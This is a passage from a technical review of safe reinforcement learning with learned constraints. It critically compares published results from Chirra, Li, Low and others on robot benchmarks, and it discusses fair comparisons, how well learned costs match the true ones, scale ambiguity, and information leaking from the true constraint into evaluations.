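Variation between seeds can't explain the gap everywhere. On Walker2d, SIM's return falls from 2,925 with known costs to 993 with feedback, and the standard error is only 18. SIM's description doesn't explain this gap either. As Chirra and colleagues describe it, SIM counts a trajectory as good if its return passes a threshold and its total cost is within the budget. This requires knowing only whether each trajectory is within the budget, and their script supplied that answer for every trajectory. By that description, the two versions of SIM would sort the same trajectories in the same way. Either the version with known costs uses them for something else, or the two versions are tuned differently.

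RLSF trains its policy with PPO-Lagrangian, so comparing the two also comes close to testing one algorithm with learned and true costs, apart from the best-seed problem. The cleanest test in Chirra and colleagues' paper transfers a learned cost from the point robot to the four-legged one. PPO-Lagrangian trained the four-legged robot with both the learned and the true cost, and both sets of figures are averages over three seeds.

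| Task | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, return | 2.69 ± 0.24 | 2.00 ± 0.27 |
| Circle, violation rate by steps | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal, return | 1.45 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.26 |
| Goal, cost (budget 40) | 40.9 | 37.3 |

The learned cost made the robot somewhat more cautious in both tasks, and it lost 26% of its return on Circle and 17% on Goal. The difference in return is nearly twice its standard error on Circle but no larger than its standard error on Goal, so three seeds can't establish a loss there. Both losses are much smaller than those in the SIM comparison, where the reporting favours the true cost.

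### How settings change the results

RLSF's results depend heavily on who runs it. The last column gives RLSF's return as a share of PPO-Lagrangian's in the same paper.

| Task | Experiment | Budget | RLSF | PPO-Lagrangian | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chirra and colleagues | 40 | 24.65 / 35.08 | 26.16 / 34.19 | 94% |
| Goal | Li and colleagues | 20 | 5.78 / 8.20 | 23.50 / 20.70 | 25% |
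| Push | Chirra and colleagues | 35 | 2.68 / 30.51 | 6.00 / 26.08 | 45% |
| Push | Li and colleagues | 35 | 1.07 / 20.05 | 4.77 / 36.17 | 22% |
| HalfCheetah | Chirra and colleagues | 0 | 2,113 / 0.6 | 2,787 / 4.2 | 76% |
| HalfCheetah | Li and colleagues | 5 | 2,084 / 3.26 | 2,619 / 4.82 | 80% |
| HalfCheetah | Low and colleagues | 25 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 3,008 / 2.1 | 82% |

The difference in Goal's budget, 40 in one paper and 20 in the other, can't be the main reason RLSF's return fell from 24.65 to 5.78. PPO-Lagrangian's return fell by only about a tenth under the same change. RLSF also finished at a cost of 8.20, well below the smaller budget. On Push, the budget was 35 in both papers, and RLSF's return still fell by 60%.

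The form of the labels is a better explanation for the drop. In Chirra and colleagues' experiments, RLSF had a label for every step on Goal and Push. Li and colleagues don't state their segment length, but they blame RLSF's caution on whole-trajectory labels, which implies that RLSF received such labels in their experiments. HalfCheetah is a useful check because RLSF was designed to use one label per episode on that task. Its share of the reference's return there is nearly the same in all three papers, whose budgets range from 0 to 25. The number of labels also differed on Goal and Push, so the table can't show how much of the drop comes from their form alone.

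The changes are large enough to reverse rankings. RLSF has the lowest return of the three learners on every robot task in Li and colleagues' experiments, but in Low and colleagues' experiments it beats TraCeS on HalfCheetah and Walker2d while incurring almost no cost. Its cost is not always low, though. On one of Low and colleagues' circling tasks with the car, it averaged a cost of 33.8 against a budget of 25, with a standard deviation of 41.7.

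Li and colleagues tested the choice of budget by setting it to 20 on all six tasks. They conclude that a single budget is uninformative because every method's return falls to near zero on Push and Button, making the methods indistinguishable. The entries are again return and cost.

| Task, with a budget of 20 | PPO-Lagrangian | PbCRL | RLSF | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,803 / 20.78 | 2,565 / 20.25 | 2,316 / 14.52 | 2,687 / 22.50 |
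| Walker2d | 3,075 / 19.54 | 2,790 / 17.84 | 2,587 / 13.87 | 2,853 / 20.43 |
| Humanoid | 6,248 / 19.68 | 5,761 / 19.20 | 5,483 / 17.27 | 6,103 / 21.84 |
| Goal | 23.50 / 20.70 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 5.78 / 8.20 | 24.26 / 26.97 |
| Push | 1.81 / 19.82 | 1.77 / 20.66 | 0.73 / 14.42 | 1.90 / 28.21 |
| Button | 2.62 / 18.50 | 1.78 / 19.10 | −2.73 / 3.37 | 1.97 / 25.72 |

The methods have similar returns on Push and Button, but their costs still differ. PPO-BT is over budget on all six tasks and RLSF on none. PbCRL, which satisfied every budget in the main results, is slightly over budget on HalfCheetah and Push in this comparison. The table has no measure of spread, so overshoots this small may be due to chance.

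The budget also determines which tasks PbCRL looks weak on. It earned 67% of the reference's return on Push and 97% on Button with the original budgets, but 98% on Push and 68% on Button with a budget of 20. The budget matters much less on the running tasks, where raising it from 5 to 20 increased PPO-Lagrangian's return by 7% on HalfCheetah, 6% on Humanoid and under 1% on Walker2d. A learner could therefore make a large error in the Walker2d budget and lose hardly any reward.

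Li and colleagues also tested whether simply training PPO-BT with a stricter budget would stop it from exceeding the true cost budget. They trained it on Goal with budgets of 18, 15 and 10, while the true budget stayed at 20. Its true cost fell, but they report a worse trade-off between return and cost than PbCRL's.

This control matters because PbCRL has a setting that makes it more cautious and PPO-BT does not. When a trajectory is labeled over budget, PbCRL trains the trajectory's learned cost to exceed a margin $\delta$, not just zero. With $\delta$ at 0.1, 1 and 2, its true cost on Goal was 27.5, 18.5 and 16.5, and its return was 24.8, 23.4 and 22.5. Part of PbCRL's advantage over PPO-BT could therefore have come from a better-chosen level of caution. Lowering PPO-BT's budget makes it more cautious too, and PbCRL reportedly still did better.

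Li and colleagues add that a designer couldn't use the stricter budgets in practice, because the real budget is implicit in the labels and nobody knows its numerical value. A designer could still move the learned boundary to add a safety margin, but would need a way to choose its size. PbCRL does this during policy training by adjusting $\delta$ until the share of trajectories it predicts to be unsafe matches the share labeled unsafe.

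### What a fair comparison holds equal

The methods should have to satisfy the same kind of constraint. PPO-Lagrangian limits average cost, whereas TraCeS requires 90% of trajectories to be acceptable. Suppose the budget is 25 and episode costs are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 8. To keep 90% of episodes within the budget, the average cost can be at most about $25-1.28\times 8\approx 14.8$. PPO-Lagrangian can average 25, which would put about half its episodes over the budget. TraCeS has the stricter constraint in this example, which would lower both its cost and its return. A matching reference method would be given the true cost and have to meet the same 90% requirement.

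The methods should also share the same code for training the policy. Low and colleagues built their learner on the PPO-Lagrangian code that produced their reference results. Li and colleagues built PbCRL on a code base called SIM-RL but built the other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, on RLSF's code, so differences in implementation could account for some of PbCRL's lead over PPO-BT. Competing learners also need the same number of labels, in the same form and from comparable trajectories, unless the experiment is testing the form of the label.

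Even when all of this is equal, two policies seldom finish at the same cost, and a higher return may just reflect more violations. One remedy is to train the reference at several budgets and compare each learner with the reference's return at the learner's own cost. Li and colleagues report PPO-Lagrangian results on Button at two budgets, which allow a crude version of this comparison. PPO-Lagrangian earned 2.62 at a cost of 18.50 and 8.96 at a cost of 38.25, so a straight line between these points rises by 0.32 per unit of cost.

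| Learner and budget on Button | Cost | Return | Reference at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PbCRL, budget 40 | 37.51 | 8.73 | 8.7 |
| PbCRL, budget 20 | 19.10 | 1.78 | 2.8 |
| PPO-BT, budget 20 | 25.72 | 1.97 | 4.9 |

With a budget of 20, PPO-BT has a slightly higher return than PbCRL. After adjusting for cost, PPO-BT's return is about 3 below the reference and PbCRL's is about 1 below. The relation between return and cost is probably not linear, so a proper comparison would need more than two budgets.

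The comparison should also include an agent trained on reward alone, to confirm that the constraint binds. Chirra and colleagues include such an agent in their driving tests, where it had far more violations than RLSF. The results for each task should cover every seed of every method and use the same measure of spread.

An experimenter could measure how much it helps to be given the cost and the budget by training one learner three times with the same policy optimiser. The learner would be given the true cost and the budget in the first run, learn the cost but be given the budget in the second, and learn both in the third. Low and colleagues' comparison of PPO-Lagrangian, RLSF and TraCeS roughly follows this design, but RLSF and TraCeS also differ in how they model the constraint.

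That difference can matter more than the information. Low and colleagues also tested a simpler model that learns a cost for each step and a single budget. It has the same declared knowledge as TraCeS and learns from the same kind of label. It went over budget on seven of the twelve tasks, and its average cost on Hopper was 284, compared with 17 for TraCeS.

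## Measuring whether the learned constraint is right

A policy can go over budget because the learner inferred the wrong constraint or because the optimiser failed to satisfy the right one. An evaluator therefore has to check both whether the learned constraint agrees with the true one and whether the policy trained on it is safe. For the first check, the evaluator compares the two constraints on a fixed set of steps or trajectories. For the second, the evaluator runs the finished policy and adds up its true cost and its return. The two checks can give different results because the policy may never visit the places where the learned constraint is wrong, or may spend most of its time in them.

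### Measures of the constraint

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of test trajectories (or steps) on which the learned constraint gives the correct label. Accuracy doesn't distinguish missed violations, where the constraint accepts an unsafe trajectory, from false alarms, where it rejects a safe one.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a learned constraint is too lenient or too strict. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test trajectories are over budget. A lenient model that accepts 200 of those 400 and rejects no safe trajectories is 80% accurate. So is a strict model that rejects all 400 but also rejects 200 of the 600 safe trajectories. A policy trained on the lenient model will probably break the true constraint, while one trained on the strict model will probably be too cautious. Separate error rates show the difference, because the lenient model misses 50% of violations and the strict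 model rejects 33% of safe trajectories. Accuracy also depends on how common violations are. If only 50 of the 1,000 trajectories were over budget, a model that accepted everything would be 95% accurate.

Accuracy also does not reflect the size of a violation. With a budget of 25, accepting a trajectory with a cost of 26 counts the same as accepting one with a cost of 500. Low and colleagues address this for the walking robot Walker2d by plotting the predicted probability that a trajectory is acceptable against its true cost. The probability stays high below the budget and drops quickly above it, and predictions vary most near the boundary, where errors matter least.

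They also check individual steps by dividing the average learned cost on steps with no true cost by the average over all steps. The ratio would be 1 if the model spread cost evenly across steps and 0 if it assigned cost only to real violations. Their ratios are well below 1. This tests only for false alarms, because a model that assigned cost to one violation in ten and to nothing else would also score 0.

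### Accuracy and safety can disagree

Li and colleagues evaluated both the learned constraint and the policy on three navigation tasks. The table compares PbCRL, PPO-BT and RLSF. The distance column gives the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions. The last column gives the policy's true cost minus the budget, so a positive number means the policy exceeded the budget.

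| Task (budget) | Method | Accuracy | Distance | True cost minus budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | PbCRL | 87% | 16.8 | −1.50 |
| | PPO-BT | 85% | 42.7 | +6.97 |
| | RLSF | 83% | 68.1 | −11.80 |
| Push (35) | PbCRL | 86% | 20.3 | −0.14 |
| | PPO-BT | 84% | 36.5 | +6.85 |
| | RLSF | 80% | 82.4 | −14.95 |
| Button (40) | PbCRL | 80% | 44.3 | −2.49 |
| | PPO-BT | 82% | 78.8 | +10.78 |
| | RLSF | 73% | 165.5 | −35.74 |

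On Button, two cost models of about the same accuracy produced policies on opposite sides of the cost budget. PPO-BT's model is 82% accurate, and its policy exceeds the budget with a true cost of 50.78. PbCRL's model is 80% accurate, and its policy stays within the budget at 37.51. With five seeds and a spread of 2 to 3 points, the accuracies are too close to rank the two models. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the gap in accuracy is little more than one standard error, while the gap in cost is about three.

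RLSF has the lowest accuracy on every task but also the lowest true cost. Most of its errors are presumably false alarms, which make a policy cautious.

RLSF's accuracy also comes from a slightly different model than the one that trained its policy. To decide whether a trajectory is safe, Li and colleagues add up the logits of RLSF's step-by-step safety probabilities, where the logit of $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The policy instead receives a cost of 1 for every step whose probability is below one half. If a trajectory has 80 steps at a probability of 0.4 and 920 steps at 0.9, the logits add up to about $-32+2{,}021$, far above zero, so the accuracy test counts it as safe. Its learned cost is 80, four times the Goal budget. RLSF can therefore be 83% accurate on Goal while its learned cost exceeds the budget for a policy whose true cost is well within it.

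Before policy training began, Low and colleagues' model correctly predicted 89% to 97% of held-out trajectory labels, depending on the task. They report this accuracy for reference and say it is not the main indicator of safety performance.

### The heavy-tail explanation

Li and colleagues attribute PPO-BT's violations to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits learned total costs to the evaluator's comparisons. The model therefore learns which trajectories are worse than others, but that ranking doesn't determine the average cost, which a CMDP limits.

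For example, suppose the budget is 25 and four trajectories have true costs of 10, 15, 20 and 95. The average is 35, which is over budget. A learner with its limit fixed at zero might assign them costs of −3, −2, −1 and 3. The model ranks every pair correctly and puts only the fourth trajectory over the limit, so it is 100% accurate. But the average learned cost is −0.75, so a policy that produced these four trajectories would satisfy the learned constraint. The labels would be the same if the worst trajectory had a true cost of 26, which would lower the true average to 17.75, or 900, which would raise it to 236.

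The missing size has to come from something other than the labels. One possible source is the structure of the model, which adds up a cost for each step. If the model learns from trajectories near the budget that a step inside a hazard has a cost of 0.1, it will assign 95 such steps a total cost of 9.5, without training on any label that measures how bad 95 steps are. This works only if the steps in episodes with very high costs resemble the steps in ordinary ones.

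Li and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model usually underestimates the average cost. A few episodes have far higher costs than the rest, so true costs have a heavy right tail, while the model tends to produce a roughly symmetric distribution. As a result, the policy stops being careful too early. Consistent with this, PPO-BT's learned costs finished close to the limit of zero (0.12 on Goal, 1.62 on Push and −0.51 on Button), while the true costs were 7 to 11 over budget.

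PbCRL's margin $\delta$ is meant to correct this. Li and colleagues prove that, after the same number of training steps, every unsafe trajectory has a higher learned cost with the margin than without it. The proof assumes that training can change each trajectory's cost independently, which isn't true of a neural network. It also doesn't show that the learned costs have a heavy tail in the usual sense, since adding 1 to the cost of every unsafe trajectory would satisfy the same inequality. Nor does it show that the resulting average is correct.

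### What the Wasserstein distance measures

To test the explanation, Li and colleagues compare the learned and true cost distributions with the 2-Wasserstein distance. For two equal-sized sets of costs, it is easy to compute. Sort both sets, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, average the squared differences, and take the square root:

$$W_2=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat C_{(i)}-C_{(i)}\big)^2}.$$

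For true costs of 10, 15, 20 and 95, a model that estimates 10, 15, 20 and 55 underestimates the tail by 40 and is correct elsewhere, so its distance is $\sqrt{1600/4}=20$. A model that estimates 30, 35, 40 and 115 has the same distance because every estimate is 20 too high. Its average is therefore too high, but the shape is exactly right.

Sorting also discards which cost belongs to which trajectory. A model that gave 95 to the safest trajectory and 10 to the most dangerous would have a distance of zero if the other two costs were right. The distance is useful only alongside accuracy or a rank correlation.

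In the table, a smaller distance goes with a final cost closer to the budget on all three tasks. The nine rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same three methods appear in the same order on every task. RLSF's large distances come from overestimated costs, so they don't show whether the Bradley–Terry model misses the tail. The pattern also doesn't hold between tasks. PbCRL has a distance of 44.3 on Button and a final cost 2.5 from the budget, while PPO-BT has a smaller distance on Goal, 42.7, but a final cost 7 from the budget.

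Li and colleagues' experiments on the margin are better evidence because they change one setting of one method.

| Task | Margin $\delta$ | Accuracy | Distance | True cost minus budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 | 84% | 38.9 | +8.05 |
| | 0.1 | 85% | 33.5 | +7.46 |
| | 1 | 87% | 16.8 | −1.50 |
| | 2 | 88% | 29.1 | −3.51 |
| Push | 0 | 83% | 36.1 | +7.50 |
| | 0.1 | 85% | 35.8 | +5.26 |
| | 1 | 86% | 20.3 | −0.14 |
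| | 2 | 86% | 23.6 | −4.09 |

Without the margin, PbCRL does about as badly as PPO-BT, so the margin seems to account for most of the improvement in safety. On Goal, raising the margin from 1 to 2 increases accuracy slightly but makes the distance much worse, and the policy stays within budget with either margin.

These results don't show that the margin works by restoring the tail, since it could also work by making all the learned costs of unsafe trajectories higher. The squared distance splits exactly into a part due to the averages and a part due to everything else:

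$$W_2^2=\big(\text{difference in averages}\big)^2+\big(W_2\text{ after both averages are set to zero}\big)^2 .$$

The two parts are 100 and 300 for the model that estimated 55 instead of 95, and 400 and 0 for the model that was 20 too high everywhere. If the heavy-tail explanation is right, the second part should fall as the margin rises from 0 to 1, but Li and colleagues report only the total. They also plot the learned costs of 5,000 Goal trajectories. PbCRL's distribution has a long right tail like the true one, while PPO-BT's looks fairly symmetric. The plot is direct evidence about the shape of the learned cost distribution, but only for one task.

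A result from their driving experiments counts against the explanation. On the blocked-road task, the distances are almost equal, 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for PPO-BT, yet they report that PPO-BT's policy exceeds the limit and PbCRL's doesn't. The difference between the two policies on this task therefore hardly affects the distance.

### A bias without a direction

Li and colleagues also report a "bias", the absolute difference between the policy's true cost and the budget. On Goal, RLSF's policy is 11.8 below the budget and PPO-BT's is 6.9 above it, so RLSF has the larger bias even though only PPO-BT breaks the constraint. RLSF's gap is still a fault, because its policy gives up most of its return. Keeping the sign, as the tables above do, shows which policies are over the budget and which are under it.

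The gap between final cost and budget, even when reported with its sign, depends partly on the policy optimiser. On Push, PbCRL finishes closer to the budget than PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true constraint, although no learned constraint can be more accurate than the true one. Differences of a unit or two are therefore weak evidence about the learned constraint.

### Why learned costs have no fixed scale

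A learned cost of 70 and a true cost of 20 may describe the same constraint. If the learner infers both the cost $\hat c_t$ and the budget $\hat b$, and every episode has $T$ steps, adding a constant $k$ to each step's cost and $kT$ to the budget changes nothing:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat c_t+k)\le \hat b+kT \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat c_t\le\hat b .$$

With $T=1{,}000$, $\hat b=20$ and $k=0.05$, every total rises by 50 and the budget becomes 70. The model still predicts the same labels, and the same policies still satisfy the constraint on average. The absolute level of the costs is therefore unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of this data can determine it. Like multiplying everything by ten, the shift doesn't harm policy optimisation.

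The equivalence fails when episodes have different lengths. Suppose a robot falls after 200 steps with an original learned total of 45, over the budget of 20. The added constant raises its total by only 10, to 55, while the budget rises by 50, to 70, so the trajectory now counts as safe. A positive constant also adds to the total at every further step, so an agent can lower its total by ending the episode early. In the Driver simulator a collision ends the episode, so a learned cost with this error would give early crashes lower totals.

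PbCRL fixes the learned budget at zero, which can mislabel safe trajectories when episodes end early, although Li and colleagues describe the choice as involving no loss of generality. With a true budget of 20 violations and episodes of 1,000 steps, and ignoring discounting, a correct cost function would assign −0.02 to a safe step and 0.98 to a violation, so a full episode with 20 violations would sum to zero. If the episode ends after 200 steps, these costs allow only 4 violations, and a trajectory with five counts as unsafe even though the true budget is 20. The choice is harmless in the navigation tasks, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, but not where a fall or a crash can end an episode.

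Training on trajectories of different lengths can also help, because their labels rule out most constants that could be added to every step's cost. Low and colleagues' checkpoint labels have this effect because they cover stretches of 20, 40, 60 steps and so on. Low and colleagues note that the simpler baseline, which learns a step cost and a budget, can fit the labels equally well with many combinations of the two, and they suggest that this contributed to its erratic results. The checkpoint labels should have removed the ambiguity from adding a constant to every step, so other ambiguities or difficulty in training may have mattered more.

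The harmful kind of ambiguity appears in the example with costs of 10, 15, 20 and 95, where compressing the largest cost leaves every label and comparison unchanged but changes which policies satisfy the constraint on average. When learned and true totals differ, an evaluator therefore needs to check whether a constant and a scale factor would remove the difference. A quick way is to fit a straight line to the learned and true totals of many equal-length trajectories. If the points curve away from the line at high costs, the learned constraint is wrong for high-cost trajectories.

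Distances between distributions need the same care because they also depend on the units. Li and colleagues don't state how they scaled the learned costs before computing theirs. The distance between two distributions can't be smaller than the difference between their averages. For RLSF on Goal, the final policy's average learned and true costs differ by 81, but the reported distance is 68.1. That distance must therefore have been computed from other trajectories or from rescaled costs, and either choice could affect the comparison between methods.

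Evaluators can compare the learned and true constraints without a common scale by taking a range of safe and unsafe policies and checking whether the constraints agree on which ones keep their average cost within the limit. This also tests average cost, the quantity that the policy optimiser uses.

### Labels for trajectories, limits for averages

The labels in these experiments describe single trajectories, while the reported constraint applies to the average cost across trajectories. Suppose the budget is 20, and 95 of 100 trajectories have zero cost while the other five have a cost of 500 each. A script labels 95% of them safe, but the average cost is 25, so the policy violates the constraint. If instead 60 trajectories have a cost of 21 and 40 have zero cost, the script labels 60% of them unsafe, but the average is 12.6 and the policy satisfies the constraint.

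The share of unsafe labels restricts the average only loosely. If 5% of trajectories are over a budget of 20, and an episode has 1,000 steps that cost 0 or 1, the average could be as low as

$$0.05\times 21\approx 1$$

or as high as

$$0.95\times 20+0.05\times 1{,}000=69 .$$

This limits what PbCRL can gain from adjusting its margin to match the labelled share of unsafe trajectories. In the example with five bad trajectories, the target is 5% whether each has a cost of 21 or 500. The adjustment can correct a model that is too lenient or too strict about individual trajectories, but it provides no information about how high the costs of the bad ones are.

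Low and colleagues require 90% of trajectories to be acceptable. This requirement applies to the labels themselves, so it avoids the mismatch during training. The policy with 95 zero-cost trajectories and five that cost 500 meets it. But that policy's average cost is 25, so with a budget of 20 it would fail their final evaluation, which grades policies by average true cost. Their main results don't include the share of acceptable trajectories, which the method is designed to control.

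Their optimiser would probably reject this policy anyway, because it works with a stricter version of the requirement. Write $\hat p$ for the predicted probability that a trajectory is acceptable. To obtain a cost that adds up over steps, Low and colleagues replace the condition that $\hat p$ averages at least 0.9 with

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log\hat p]\le-\log 0.9\approx 0.105 .$$

Any policy that meets this condition also meets the original one, but a policy can meet the original and fail this one. If 5% of trajectories are bad, and the model gives good trajectories a probability of 1 and bad ones 0.001, the average of $\hat p$ is 0.95, which meets the original condition. The average of $-\log\hat p$ is $0.05\times 6.9\approx 0.35$, more than three times the limit. With these predictions, the limit allows only about 1.5% of trajectories to be bad. If the model gave bad trajectories a probability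 of 0.1, the limit would allow 4.6%. How strict the constraint is therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as on the designer's choice of 90%.

Low and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the two conditions. The bound shrinks as $\hat p$ varies less between trajectories, but they acknowledge that it can be very loose for long episodes. Reporting both the true average cost and the share of acceptable trajectories would show which requirement a policy meets.

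### States the training data did not cover

All of these measures depend on the test trajectories. Training a policy changes which trajectories the agent produces, because it looks for reward wherever the learned cost is low. Suppose a model is right everywhere except in one corner of the room, where it misses all violations. If test trajectories spend 0.5% of their steps there, the errors lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point. If the corner turns out to be a shortcut, the trained policy might spend 6% of its steps there, adding 60 to the true cost of every 1,000-step episode while the learned cost stays the same. High accuracy on old trajectories is therefore weak evidence about a new policy, and Li and colleagues don't state which trajectories they used to measure accuracy.

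Chirra and colleagues trained RLSF's classifier during the first 250,000 steps of an experiment and tested it on trajectories from the next 50,000. It was less accurate on trajectories with many unfamiliar states than on the rest. Each trajectory had a single label that was applied to every step, so the test measured how well the classifier predicted those labels, many of which are wrong for individual steps. The result supports their decision to request labels for unfamiliar trajectories, but doesn't measure the error in the learned cost.

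When Li and colleagues trained the cost model only on trajectories collected beforehand, the policy's true cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, over budget on both. When they also labelled some of the policy's own trajectories during training, the costs fell to 18.50 and 34.86. This second method also adjusts its margin, so the improvement may not come from the new labels alone. Returns fell too, from 24.79 to 23.41 on Goal and from 3.77 to 3.20 on Push, as expected from a more cautious policy.

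Training a different robot with the learned cost is a harder test, because a new body moves differently and reaches different states. Chirra and colleagues trained the four-legged Doggo with the cost learned on a simple robot, Point. They froze the cost model, so it could not be updated if Doggo reached unsafe states that the model wrongly labeled safe. Doggo still stayed within budget on Goal and had fewer violations on Circle than when trained with the true cost.

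Doggo is a poor agent for this test, though, because it hardly manages the tasks. Even with the true cost, its return was only about 6% of that of Point's best run on each task. On Circle, a robot that barely gets around the circle seldom reaches the walls, so a low violation rate would be likely under almost any learned cost. Goal is more informative because Doggo's cost was close to the budget of 40 whether it was trained with the true cost or the learned one. It evidently spent time in hazards, and the learned cost limited that time by about the right amount. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on reward alone, which would show how much the constraint reduced unsafe behavior.

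The learned cost for Circle may also have encoded a different rule from the true cost. The lidar doesn't detect the walls to the left and right, and the transferred cost model didn't receive the robot's own readings. If those readings included the compass, the model's inputs would show how far the robot was from the centre but not in which direction. The safest rule it could learn would then be to keep the robot near the centre, which forbids many safe positions along with the unsafe ones. Doggo's lower violation rate and lower return on Circle would both fit such a rule.

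An evaluator could check this without new training by running the frozen cost model on Doggo's recorded trajectories, comparing its output with the true cost at every step, and counting missed violations and false alarms separately. Mapping the false alarms would show whether they lie above and below the centre, where the true constraint has no wall.

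## How evaluations leak information the learner should not have

Leakage occurs when the true constraint affects the learner or the choice of the reported model in a way that the problem statement doesn't allow. An evaluator can grade a frozen cost model or a finished policy against the true cost without leakage, because nothing the learner does afterwards depends on the grade. But if the evaluator grades ten cost models this way and reports the policy trained on the best one, the true cost has influenced which policy is reported.

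### A test for leakage

A simple test for leakage is to hold every declared input fixed, change the true constraint, and see whether the output changes. The declared inputs are whatever the problem statement gives the learner, such as the reward, the labels and sometimes the budget. The output is the policy the experimenter reports.

Suppose a learner receives comparisons and over-budget labels, and no labelled trajectory has a cost above 20 but no higher than 25. The script then produces the same labels whether the budget is 20 or 25. Given the same random seed, a learner that has only the labels must return the same policy in both cases. If the policies differ, the learner must have received information about the budget some other way. The same policy can still get different grades, since an average true cost of 23 is over a budget of 20 but within a budget of 25.

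If the learner is given the budget, the experimenter can change the cost function instead. For example, increasing a hazard's radius from 0.30 to 0.31 metres changes no labels if the robot was never between those two distances from its centre on a labelled step.

Write $I$ for the declared inputs, $\omega$ for the random seeds, and $M$ for the true constraint. The reported policy is the result of some procedure $F$, and there is no leakage if

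$$F(I,\omega,M)=F(I,\omega,M')$$

for every pair of constraints $M$ and $M'$ that would produce the same declared inputs.

Most learners generate new trajectories as they train, so changing the constraint would soon change the labels, and the policies could diverge even without a leak. To prevent this, the experimenter can record every label in one run and replay them in a second run, where the simulator returns a meaningless value in place of the cost. With the same seeds, the second run should repeat the first. Some hardware doesn't repeat calculations exactly, so the experimenter also needs two runs with the constraint unchanged to see how much difference to expect.

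Replaying labels tests only the program. People also decide which trajectories to collect, which settings to use and when to stop training, and those decisions are part of $F$. The experimenter can include them in the test by writing down a rule for each decision and checking that the rule uses only declared inputs.

Researchers can use the true cost to design a task without leaking information to the learner. Liu and colleagues rejected highway speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second because the recorded cars often started above them, which made a violation unavoidable. Their choice determined the constraint every learner had to infer without helping any of them infer it.

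### Trajectories from an agent that knew the cost

The choice of trajectories can carry information even when every label is legitimate. Most of PbCRL's queries used trajectories from a "PPO-Lag agent", but Li and colleagues don't specify which cost trained it. In their experiments section, the name means the reference method, but in the appendix it also refers to the optimiser that trains PbCRL's own policy on the learned cost. PbCRL trains its cost model before any policy, so it had no learned cost yet when the agent collected these trajectories. The agent therefore very probably trained on the true cost, though the text doesn't confirm it.

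An agent whose cost stays near the budget would make the labels more informative. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, PPO with no constraint had an average cost of about 60 on the Goal task, three times the budget that Li and colleagues use there. If 95% of an agent's episodes were over budget, a label marking whether an episode went over would provide at most 0.29 bits, compared with up to about 1 bit for an agent near the budget.

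The trajectories would also show what high-reward behaviour within the budget looks like. They would therefore resemble expert demonstrations, which Li and colleagues describe as expensive and sometimes infeasible to collect. Their method is meant to work without such demonstrations. If the agent did train on the true cost, nobody could collect the same data in a real application, because training the agent would require the cost function that the learner is supposed to find.

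The PbCRL paper describes the competing methods as fully online, which suggests that PPO-BT learned from labels on its own trajectories. With the margin $\delta$ set to zero, PbCRL is close to PPO-BT in design but has the extra data, so comparing their results gives some idea of how much that data helped.

| Task (budget) | PbCRL without the margin, return / cost | PPO-BT, return / cost |
|---|---|---|
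| Goal (20) | 24.55 / 28.05 | 24.26 / 26.97 |
| Push (35) | 4.15 / 42.50 | 4.09 / 41.85 |

The results are nearly the same, so the extra data gave PbCRL no visible advantage by itself. The margin may still work less well without that data. An experimenter could test this by training the full method on the same number of labels, with trajectories from an agent that knew only the reward.

Using such data is defensible. A company may already have recordings of human drivers, or of a controller that behaves safely, and could pay people to label them. Trajectories from a safe agent would then be an ordinary input, like the expert trajectories in inverse constrained reinforcement learning, and the problem statement should list them.

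### Inputs that point to the constraint

A constraint model usually has to learn which readings matter. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the half-cheetah has 18 readings, but the true limit depends only on the $x$-coordinate. An experimenter who gave the constraint model only that reading would have solved much of the problem in advance.

Restricting the classifier's input to $x$ would matter a great deal. The expert runs forward and the early, unconstrained policy runs backward, so they differ in speed and joint movement as well as position. A classifier given all 18 readings can separate them by gait and learn that running backward is forbidden. If it has only $x$, it must learn the right kind of rule, one about position.

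Choosing the model's inputs to match the true constraint leaks information about that constraint. An expert that always runs forward satisfies both a limit on position and a limit on backward speed, so the demonstrations could be identical under either constraint. If the experimenter gives the model position $x$ in the first case and speed in the second, the learned constraints will differ even though the demonstrations are the same.

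The papers discussed here contain no confirmed case of such a leak. Liu and colleagues plot each learned constraint against the feature that defines the true one, and note that they hid this information from the agents during training. A reader can check such a statement by looking in a method's configuration files for a list of the readings the constraint model receives.

Chirra and colleagues restricted the inputs in their transfer experiments. On the Goal task, most of the motion readings they removed have little to do with the cost, so the model had fewer irrelevant patterns to learn. The restriction is harmless because they state it and needed it to move the learned cost to a different robot.

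Restricting the learner's inputs can be legitimate even when the choice relies on knowledge of the constraint. An engineer may well know that the danger depends on position without knowing where the limit is. Yifru and Baheri give their learner a formula template for this reason, and they disclose it. A paper that restricts the inputs should disclose the restriction and also report a run with all the readings, so that comparing the two results shows how much the prior knowledge helped.

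### Settings chosen by their true cost

In one confirmed case, Papadopoulos and Vouros state openly that they tuned SafeQIL and the competing methods towards a better trade-off between reward and measured cost, although the learner in their problem cannot observe costs. Someone who had only the 40 demonstrations could not have tuned the methods this way.

They gave the competing methods the same advantage. On the Goal task, they tried all three published configurations of MECL and all nine of VICRL. They also adjusted a regularisation coefficient in MECL for each task. The ranking of the methods is therefore less suspect than the costs, which are probably lower than a user without access to the true cost would get.

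The results for MECL show how much the choice of configuration can matter. MECL was run once with its own best configuration and once with the best configuration for VICRL. Each entry gives reward, then cost.

| Task | MECL's own configuration | VICRL's configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 23.2 / 62.6 | −0.5 / 42.8 |
| Circle | 28.4 / 177.9 | 8.2 / 34.1 |
| Button | 0.3 / 222.0 | −15.8 / 145.9 |

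On Circle, the second configuration cut the cost by four fifths but also lost most of the reward. An experimenter who can see the true cost can choose between these outcomes. Tuning doesn't work for every method, though, since even VICRL's best configuration for Goal had a higher cost than SAC with no constraint.

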